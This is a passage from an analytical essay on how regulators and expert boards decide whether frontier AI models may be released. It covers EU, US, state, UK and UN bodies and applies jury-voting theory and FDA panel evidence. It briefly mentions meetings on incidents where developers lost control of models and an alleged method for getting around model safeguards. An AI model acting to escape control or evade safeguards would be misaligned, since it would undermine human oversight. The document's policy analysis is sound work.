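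Alerts must give reasons, and the panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations unless they contain sensitive information. But the regulation has no rule on minority views, so a member who disagrees has no guaranteed place to explain why. Failed proposals could be even harder to trace. If 30 of the 60 members wanted an alert, they would fall one vote short, and the regulation would not require anyone to tell the public that half the panel had wanted one.

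Once a complete alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request measures or close the alert. If it turns down a request for information, it must tell the panel why, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The panel's power is therefore to make the Office decide by a deadline.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appoints the members of the scientific panel, who must publish declarations of interest and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025) recounted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that EU governments had pressed for national quotas. Each member state was to have at least one expert, and four fifths of the seats had to go to nationals of EU states or their close trading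 partners, such as Norway. Zenner doubted that every small country had someone with deep knowledge of the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use an exception that lets it depart from the limits for each country if it cannot otherwise get the necessary expertise.

The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. It lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' nominee for chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Three members, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, had been among the nine chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter. They know the rules well but would be judging how well their own work performs.

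On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how far humans can still monitor models, and AI systems that help build their successors. The Commission's notice lists these subjects but includes no conclusions and does not indicate whether anyone proposed an alert.

### The United States: a voluntary test

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. It gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic espionage and codes, the power to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director must consult officials from the White House and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others, but does not need their agreement. The order calls for classified tests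 of models' cyber abilities as the basis for this decision.

Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing system.

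Under this procedure, the NSA director makes a finding about only one kind of capability. The order does not require a finding on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient or whether the residual risk is acceptable. It also has no provision for cases where officials spend 30 days with a model and conclude that nobody should release it.

The rest of the procedure is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had completed the detailed framework by the start of August without publishing it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public learned from Altman that OpenAI had submitted Astra. He called the process "productive" but did not say what the reviewers found.

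Secrecy makes sense for tests of cyberattack ability, because publishing them could help attackers and would let companies train their models to pass. Keeping the decision procedure secret is harder to justify, because the government could disclose who takes part, what standard they apply and what they may conclude without revealing the test questions. A Semafor columnist suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. On this view, the real purpose of the testing is to give officials early knowledge of new capabilities, and nobody should expect them to certify a model as safe. The order's text is fairly consistent with this view.

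### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security risks. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that the directive required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, including its own staff outside the country. The company suspended both models worldwide.

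The dispute was partly about evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had examined a demonstration of the alleged method for getting around the models' safeguards and found only minor weaknesses, of a kind that other widely available models shared. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no comparable account, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

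On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

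"Approve" is a licensing term, and Trump's order had disclaimed licensing. Approval is still legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer covers only the section on testing and the order leaves the existing powers of government departments unchanged. But a company that has watched a rival lose its two best products for over two weeks will probably not treat a request for voluntary testing as optional. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers".

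The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. Both descriptions fit the events of June. Under a formal licensing system, a company would at least know which standard it had to meet and whom to appeal to. The government could have published its reasons afterwards without acting any more slowly. Its defence would be speed, since it restricted two models at once and reversed the decision in 18 days.

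### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. President Joe Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* noted that its focus moved towards American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI. The centre still tested models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

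Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director as well.

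The chain of command has also become unclear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, six months earlier to help manage the centre, and that the administration now planned for three of the centre's senior staff to report to them. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who described an informal arrangement of this kind.

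Critics told the news agency that political officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. The second argument has some merit, because the centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a finding that never reaches a decision-maker is of little use. The report does not identify any finding that officials changed, but the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would find it very hard to notice such a change.

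### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk and how they review the results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes.

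The law does not require a committee, a vote or a veto, so a company whose chief executive decides alone can comply by describing that arrangement and following it. A company faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish what the law requires, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. State officials therefore check whether a company did what it said it would, not whether its model is safe. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one.

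New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving officials and courts a safety standard to apply. Hochul and the legislature agreed to replace this ban with disclosure rules close to California's, along with a new state office to oversee them and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

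### The United Kingdom: testing without a licence

The UK's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It tests models by agreement with the companies, often before release, and publishes some of the results. It does not license models and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

The institute's influence comes from the quality of its staff. The chairs of the EU's Code held it up as an example in their statement, noting that it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". It used its own headhunters, hired quickly and paid far more than usual government salaries.

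The institute ran out of time to finish testing Astra, and under this arrangement it could not make OpenAI wait, as a regulator with the power to license models could have. It could only report what it had found so far, and OpenAI's leadership decided how much weight to give those findings.

### Two panels that summarise the evidence

Two international bodies assess the state of knowledge about AI without judging whether a particular model should be released. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and the independent writers have the final say over the text.

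The writers can report a disagreement as a finding instead of agreeing on a single conclusion. The first full edition, from January 2025, did this for the risk of humans losing control of AI. Some experts considered it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. Readers learn more from this than from a compromise everyone could accept. But they cannot tell which experts held which view, or how many held each, so they cannot check later whose judgement was better.

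The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that should inform policy without prescribing it. The founding resolution gives more detail on who may serve than on how members should settle disagreements. For example, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The clearest dissent so far has come from governments, and it concerned the panel and its membership rather than any scientific finding. When the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

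| Body | Decision rule | Is dissent recorded? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Simple majority of all members to issue an alert | The regulation does not require it | Advisory, but the AI Office must respond within two weeks |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Decision by the institution | No provision in the panel's regulation | Binding |
| NSA director | One official, after consultation | The testing process is classified | Designates a model; testing is voluntary |
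| US Commerce Department, export controls | Not public | Not publicly | Binding |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Not public | Not publicly | Advisory |
| California and New York authorities | They do not rule on a model's safety | Does not apply | Binding duties to disclose |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staff report test results, without a formal ruling | No formal procedure | Advisory |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers settle the text | Yes, as a range of views without names | Advisory |
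| UN scientific panel | Left largely to the panel | States' votes on the membership are public | Advisory |

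## Voting: how majorities, supermajorities and vetoes turn opinions into a finding

Of the bodies described so far, only the EU's scientific panel has a published voting threshold. The threshold affects whether a board more often clears a dangerous model or holds back a safe one. AI boards have left almost no record of votes, but mathematicians and economists have studied juries since the eighteenth century, and American drug panels have voted in public for decades.

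### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gets the right answer when there are two options and one of them is correct. Suppose a board has *n* members, an odd number, and each is right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

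Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. If *r* is above one half, *P* rises as the board grows and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and with more tosses the majority is more likely to land on the true side.

If seven members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time. If the board clears a model only when all seven agree, an unsafe model gets through 0.02% of the time (0.3^7), because every member has to be wrong. But a safe model gets through only about 8% of the time, because every member has to be right. With two members who each hold a veto, as may be the case at Anthropic, an unsafe model would get through 9% of the time and a safe one 49%.

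The theorem applies only to questions with a factual answer that votes can get right or wrong. Whether a model can do what a capability threshold describes is such a question, at least in principle. Whether a residual risk is acceptable also depends on values, and the theorem doesn't help when board members disagree about those. Members must also be answering the same question, and some participants in Anthropic's staff survey apparently were not.

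### How many votes a clearance should need

The best number of votes follows from the costs of the two errors, *D* for clearing a dangerous model and *H* for holding back a safe one. Put in terms of odds, the rule given earlier is to clear a model only when the odds that it is safe exceed *D*/*H*. If the probability of danger before the vote is *p*, the odds of safety start at (1 − *p*)/*p*. Each vote to clear multiplies them by *r*/(1 − *r*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. When the votes to clear outnumber the votes against by *m*, the board should therefore clear the model if

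(1 − *p*)/*p* × (*r*/(1 − *r*))^*m* > *D*/*H*.

Solving for *m* gives the lead that a clearance needs:

*m* > [ln(*D*/*H*) + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))] / ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

The table applies this to the board of seven, with even odds before the vote.

| Votes needed to clear | Unsafe models cleared | Safe models cleared | Best rule when *D*/*H* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 87.4% | 0.4 to 2.3 |
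| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 64.7% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 32.9% | 12.7 to 69 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 8.2% | 69 to 377 |

At the ratio of 99 used earlier, unanimity is the best rule for this board, but its expected loss is only about 6% lower than if the board refused every model without reviewing it. Above a ratio of 377, even a unanimous vote would not justify clearance.

The number of votes needed depends heavily on what the members believed beforehand. If they started out 90% confident that the model was safe, five votes out of seven would be enough at the same ratio of 99. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, an essay on when supermajorities give the most correct decisions, the best majority likewise depends on the prior bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

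The formula sets the required lead in votes rather than the required fraction of votes. At a ratio of 99, a board of 21 such members needs a lead of seven, which is 14 votes to 7. The board would then clear about 72% of safe models and only 0.06% of unsafe ones, far better than seven people under a unanimity rule. On these assumptions, a company that worries about both errors should enlarge its board before it requires a larger lead.

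The EU scientific panel's threshold for raising an alert is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. A false alert creates some work for the AI Office over two weeks, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model in use. A fairly small minority should therefore be able to raise an alert, yet the regulation requires 31 of the 60 members. A threshold of one third, which the panel already uses for requests for information, would probably have been high enough to prevent a flood of alerts that the office would stop reading carefully.

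### Members differ in ability

Equal votes waste information when some members are better judges than others. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the ideal weight of each member's vote as a logarithm that depends on how often the member errs in each direction. Under this formula, a member who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time.

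In one of their examples, a group has three members, two of whom are right two times out of three while the third is always right. A majority vote gives the correct answer in eight cases out of nine. If the two weaker members agree to vote on opposite sides whatever they think, the expert decides alone and the group is always right. A real board seldom knows so precisely who its best judge is, and companies have good reason to distrust anyone who volunteers to be that judge. But the example shows why the votes of a biologist and a browser-security expert should not count equally on every question. It also shows the risk of adding members just to enlarge a board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that bigger groups decide better, because a new member may be much worse than the existing ones.

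### When everyone reads the same report

The weakest assumption is that votes are independent, and secret ballots don't guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes that don't influence each other can still be wrong together if they have a common cause, such as shared evidence, a shared method or a shared way of framing the question. The members of an AI company's board have all three. They read a single capabilities report, which one group of staff wrote from one set of tests.

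Dietrich and List (2004) show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a group with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than 1. Members can correct one another's misreadings of a report, but adding more of them doesn't fix errors in the report itself.

Suppose that the report on a model points to the correct verdict nine times out of ten, and that each of seven members reads it correctly three times out of four. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is now right 84% of the time instead of 87%. The unanimity rule loses much more of its protection. It now lets an unsafe model through 1.3% of the time, roughly 60 times as often as with independent members, because one misleading report can lead all seven to the wrong verdict.

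Dietrich and List also proved that shared evidence may make it impossible for a jury of any size to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the same holds for a board judging safety. If the report misleads one time in ten, no vote among its readers, however large or lopsided, can multiply the odds of safety by more than nine. Members who began 90% confident would end at odds of about 81 to 1, still short of the 99 to 1 in the example. A second report with the same error rate, written by other people from other tests, would multiply the odds by nine again if it agreed. Commissioning that report would help the board more than any change to its voting rule. In the Astra case, the outside laboratory Irregular gave OpenAI such a second source, and its results partly disagreed with OpenAI's own.

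Unanimity among people with the same background is weak evidence for the same reason. The 16 reassuring answers in Anthropic's survey came from colleagues at one company, so they were much weaker evidence than 16 independent answers would have been. On the EU panel, the other members could copy the judgement of the three who have access to a company's documents, as voters copy an "opinion leader" in some theorists' models.

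### Voting against one's own opinion

Even members who all want the right answer may have a reason to vote against what they believe. Suppose one member of a seven-person board thinks a model is unsafe, and the board clears models only by unanimous vote. Her vote matters only if the other six vote to clear the model, since otherwise it is held back anyway. But if six competent colleagues all think the model is safe, she is probably mistaken, so she votes to clear it.

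Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this reasoning in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), for juries that must be unanimous to convict. If every juror always reasoned this way, a unanimous vote would carry no information and it would be foolish to defer to it. In equilibrium, jurors who privately favour acquittal therefore vote to convict only some of the time. They showed that the risks of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty then persist however large the jury is, whereas under rules short of unanimity both risks shrink towards zero as the jury grows.

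If the board of seven treats both errors as equally bad and starts with even odds that the model is safe, then in equilibrium members who think it unsafe vote to clear it 70% of the time. The board clears 19% of unsafe models and blocks 48% of safe ones. A simple majority would make each error only 12.6% of the time, so the stricter rule produces more errors of both kinds.

However, this result depends on how much worse a wrong clearance is than a wrong refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, a member with doubts will vote for clearance only if the odds that the model is safe are at least 99 to 1. Knowing that six colleagues favour clearance raises the odds to only about 69 to 1, so she votes against it and honest voting is stable. Members start to suppress their doubts when the rule is stricter than they think the stakes warrant. If they privately think a wrong clearance is only 10 times as bad,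 those with doubts vote for clearance 22% of the time, and the board clears about 0.4% of unsafe models, 18 times as many as under honest voting. A company that imposes unanimity on people who don't share its stated fear of catastrophe will therefore get less protection than honest voting would provide.

In Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's main model, the best voting threshold is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in some mixture of the two. The board's designer can therefore set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error would be, without guessing how strategically members will vote. This no longer holds when members have different degrees of certainty, as people assessing an AI model surely do.

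Some theorists doubt that people reason like this, because it takes several steps of inference and many voters care about expressing their honest opinion even if their vote makes no difference. That motive is strongest in large electorates, where one vote hardly ever decides the outcome, but on a board of seven one vote often does.

### Discussion before the vote

Peter Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer in a 2000 article, first circulated as *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He pointed out that real juries talk before they vote, and that a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal, so prosecutors may retry the case. Coughlan identified conditions under which honest voting is then an equilibrium, and in such an equilibrium unanimity made fewer errors than any other rule.

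An AI board is in a fairly similar position to a jury whose trial can end in a mistrial. OpenAI's advisers can ask for a deeper investigation or more tests of the safeguards, so a lone objector can be heard without having to block the product. That makes it easier to object and, provided that the company waits for the extra tests, removes some of the pressure to go along with the others.

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in *Deliberative voting* (2007) that if members can talk freely before voting, all voting rules except the two kinds of unanimity (to convict or to acquit) allow the same set of outcomes. The proof relies on an observation that David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen set out in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*. Members can pool their information, see which decision it favours, and all vote for that decision. If everyone else votes the same way and the rule doesn't require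 unanimity, no single member can change the result, so no one has a reason to vote differently. This holds whether the rule requires four votes or six.

The voting rule still matters. The theorem is about what could happen under each rule, and a group may settle into different habits under different rules. It also excludes unanimity, because under that rule one person can still block a decision after discussion ends. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that unanimity can support fully honest discussion only if all members know they share identical preferences. A board with a head of product and a head of security seldom meets that condition. A head of security with a veto may keep quiet about a reassuring test result for fear that it will weaken the case for delay, and the head of product may do the same with an alarming one.

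### Jury experiments

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the strategic theory with students in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). The experimenters randomly chose one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with seven blue and three red. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and its color matched the jar's majority color 70% of the time. Groups of three or six then voted on which jar it was, deciding by majority or by unanimity. Under the unanimity rule, a group chose one particular jar only if every member voted for it, and otherwise its decision was the other jar.

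Under unanimity, many students voted against what their own ball indicated. The theory predicts that students whose ball indicated "acquittal" would vote to "convict" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%, so the rate rose with group size, as predicted, but by less.

That shortfall made wrong convictions much less likely. If students with an "innocent" ball had voted to convict 65% of the time, a group of six would have wrongly convicted in about 19% of cases. At 48%, the figure drops to about 7%, assuming that everyone with a "guilty" ball votes to convict, because all six have to agree. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, unanimity led to fewer wrong convictions than majority rule in the experiment. People do vote strategically, but a minority that is moderately resistant to switching is enough to preserve much of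 unanimity's protection.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, tested how talking before a vote affects the decision. Each group had nine members, again with private draws that were right 70% of the time, and needed five, six or nine votes. In some sessions members could exchange messages before voting, and in some they had conflicting interests. The three rules led to clearly different results without messages, but messages reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. Members mostly told the whole group honestly what they had drawn. The groups had a lot to gain from this, because nine pooled draws point to the right jar about 90% of the time.

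The students could also talk for free. When messages have a cost, voting rules again produce different results, and groups keep communicating a lot only where everyone must agree. The evidence was also simple enough to share in a sentence like "My ball was red." A virologist's sense that a model's advice would save a novice several weeks is harder to put into words and much harder for a colleague to check. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich make a similar distinction between factual knowledge, which members can pass on easily, and intuitions, which others can judge only by the speaker's reputation. AI boards deal with a lot of both, so discussion probably helps them less than it helped the students.

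### What drug panels show about the order of voting

The closest thing to a large record of expert votes on safety comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug, and it can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. Committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. The agency worried that the first few votes were influencing the rest, so around 2007 it switched to simultaneous voting.

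The switch from sequential to simultaneous voting created a natural experiment, which Newham and Midjord (2018) studied in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* using more than ten thousand votes from before and after it. Members who vote at the same moment cannot copy one another's votes, so comparing the two periods can show how much copying went on before. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only about 9% of the votes in sequential ballots were actually herd votes. The second figure is much lower because the early votes were often split or already agreed with the member's own view.

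On a committee of 11, a rate of 9% means about one vote per question. That vote can decide a close question or make a divided panel seem united. The share of questions ending in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% under the old procedure to 26% after the change. Other things may also have changed, such as the difficulty of the questions, but we would expect such a drop if part of the earlier agreement was imitation.

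A simultaneous vote still follows a discussion in which someone has to speak first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the vote was simultaneous. This fits poorly with simple herding, in which late voters join the winning side. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, where any herding would have been most complete. It suggests that the order of speaking matters separately from the order of voting. A board could easily reduce both effects by having members write down a judgement before the discussion starts.

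### Should expert panels vote at all?

The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees. In a report on lessons from the agency, Daval and Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School describe the committees as a source of scientific insight and credibility. In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, they and their colleagues counted committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved the drug after about 97% of votes in favour and about a third of votes against. The high rate of agreement does not prove that the votes influenced the agency, since it and its experts look at the same data and would often have agreed anyway.

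The best-known disagreement between the FDA and an advisory committee shows how much depends on the question put to a vote. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether one successful trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that it worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. Seven months later the agency approved the drug on grounds the committee had not voted on, that the drug removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

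In 2024 Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, argued for more discussion and fewer votes. The case for this is that officials learn more from experts' reasons than from a count, and that a yes-or-no question forces members to reduce a conditional opinion to one word, which investors and reporters then treat as the verdict. George Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre in 2025, wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs altogether, partly because of the work they create.

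Without a vote, an agency can describe a panel's discussion in whatever way suits it. Because the committee voted on aducanumab, nobody could claim that its opinion had been mixed. FDA committees already vote and explain their reasons, so the choice between the two is partly false. Califf's argument for fewer votes is stronger when the question is badly framed, but the remedy is to let the panel help write it.

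### Axon and Meta

A few technology companies have set up boards that do vote. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

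The board's vote of eight to four against the plan did not bind the company, which then announced a plan that went well beyond the one the board had rejected. The public reaction and the resignations stopped it for the time being. The count was still useful because it gave outsiders a plain fact to cite against the announcement. It also showed that four of the experts had been willing to let a trial go ahead, which a bare statement of opposition would have hidden.

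Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, has more power over a narrower subject, Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A panel of five tries to reach consensus and votes by majority if it can't. A majority of the whole board must then approve the draft. Meta promised to obey rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it may reject the board's advice on general policy. Meta helped choose the members and pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the board's money over an unwelcome decision.

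A majority of Meta's Oversight Board could order the company to remove or restore a post, but the board had no vote on the rules that applied to millions of others. This limit became clear in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later complained that Meta had made these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI company's review board would be in a similar position if it could veto one release while management rewrote the capability thresholds.

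### What carries over to a company's own board

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members' errors fall in both directions. The leadership that appoints a company's board can bias those errors in one direction, without any bad faith, by choosing people who share its optimism. Suppose that each of seven members recognises a safe model 85% of the time but an unsafe one only 55% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority vote would clear 39% of unsafe models, three times as many as if each member recognised both kinds 70% of the time. If each member recognised fewer than half of all unsafe models, adding more members like them would make a majority vote less safe.

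The drug panels' evidence on financial ties is only mildly reassuring. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts, by the FDA's narrow definition, were slightly more likely to vote for approval. By a broader definition they were less likely to, and expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did. But the FDA's record doesn't cover people who, like OpenAI's advisers, judge their own employer's products and have more to lose than an academic with a consulting contract.

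The finding on herding is easier to transfer, and the effect may well be larger inside a company, where the first person to speak may be another member's boss. The results on shared evidence apply fully, since these boards are small and depend on reports by the company's own staff. Strategic voting is less of a concern, because a few colleagues who meet often can tell each other what they think. A doubter also has good reason to vote honestly if, as the companies' own talk of catastrophe implies, wrongly approving a system is much worse than wrongly rejecting it.

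Within a week, a company could have every member of its review board submit a private vote before the meeting, appoint one or two members whom its leadership cannot remove, and give them a report from a laboratory it does not control. But under OpenAI's published rules, the chair could disregard even a lopsided vote.

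## Consensus and decision by a chair

Many expert groups decide without voting. They either discuss a proposal until nobody objects, or advise one person who then decides. AI companies mostly describe the second arrangement in their published procedures, but their advisory panels may well use the first to agree on their advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), for example, has no published voting rule.

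### How silence becomes a decision

The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino, whom Novak interviewed in *Comment s’arrêtent les décisions collectives*, calls the first procedure "apparent consensus". Members discuss a question until someone, usually the chair, proposes what seems to be the outcome. If a few people approve and the rest stay silent, the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone objects, even mildly, the discussion resumes until someone makes a new proposal. If every proposal draws an objection, the group has to meet again.

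Urfalino's article *The Rule of Non-Opposition* treats the absence of opposition as a decision rule in its own right. The group considers proposals one after another instead of against each other, and stops when it notices that nobody is objecting. It can decide without knowing what its members prefer, because they only have to consent. The article contrasts this consent with the approval that members give in a vote. A member who consents by staying silent may agree but see no need to say so, have reservations, be undecided, trust a better-qualified colleague, or disagree but lack an argument that the others would accept.

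Apparent consensus is easy to miss, even for people who use it. The political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff followed a party in a Swiss canton for a year, and about a third of the roughly 200 decisions they observed did not fit any of the categories they had prepared. The French commission that authorises medicines used apparent consensus from 1978 until about 2000, although its members believed they were applying a unanimity rule.

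Unanimity requires every member to agree, while apparent consensus requires only that nobody objects. The World Trade Organization's rules use the weaker standard, under which a decision has consensus if no member present formally objects, as Van den Bossche explains in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. A country that misses the meeting therefore makes the proposal easier to pass, whereas an absent member of the EU's scientific panel counts against an alert.

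Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, argues that few people can block a consensus, although in theory anyone can. An objection that comes after the group has begun to converge looks like bad manners, and powerful members can risk that more easily than weak ones. In a committee of experts, an objection stops a proposal only if the others accept the reasons for it. If the group can fall back on a majority vote, an objector only brings about a vote that she will lose. SAG falls back on a decision by the chair, which weakens an objector in the same way.

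A board that decides by consensus can approve an unsafe model because members with doubts stay silent. Take the board of seven from the discussion of voting, whose members each judge a model correctly 70% of the time, and suppose that members with doubts voice them only half the time. The board would then hear no objection to an unsafe model 4.9% of the time (0.65^7), compared with 0.02% if every member had to vote honestly. It would approve a safe model 32% of the time. If it voted instead and required six votes out of seven, it would approve about as many safe models but only 0.4% of unsafe ones, so on these assumptions voting would be much better.

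One advantage of this procedure is that it can give better judges more weight, as voting theory does, without anyone having to calculate the weights. Some experts on the French commission told Urfalino that they were glad to carry less weight than a colleague who specialised in the disease in question. However, the procedure also gives weight to rank and self-confidence. The Open Group, a body that sets technical standards, tells its participants never to assume that silence means agreement. A chair can follow that advice by asking each member in turn, although this makes the procedure much closer to unanimity.

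### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission assessments of climate research, has the most complete written consensus procedure of the expert bodies described here. Scientists write its reports, each of which includes a Summary for Policymakers. Governments "approve" the summary line by line but only "accept" the chapters behind it (IPCC, 2013). Acceptance means governments find the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content.

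De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens to each sentence or figure in the summary:

1. The session opens it for discussion. If no delegation comments, it stands.
2. If delegations object, the authors, who sit on a podium, defend the text or suggest new wording.
3. If that fails, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller meeting. A few unhappy delegations may form a "huddle" at the back of the room. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, which can last for days and has two neutral government delegates as its chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
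4. The new text returns to the full session, which agrees to it when nobody asks for the floor.
5. If no compromise works, the disagreement can go into a footnote or the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

The authors have considerable power in this process because the summary must be consistent with the chapters, and changing a statement without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

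If the IPCC cannot reach consensus, its rules require it to explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Scientific differences go into the report, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the session. According to a slide by the panel's chair, Skea (2025), lead authors must also record views that are scientifically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus. In practice, governments do not like to be named in the summary and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes, which fewer people will read.

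### Does approval weaken the findings?

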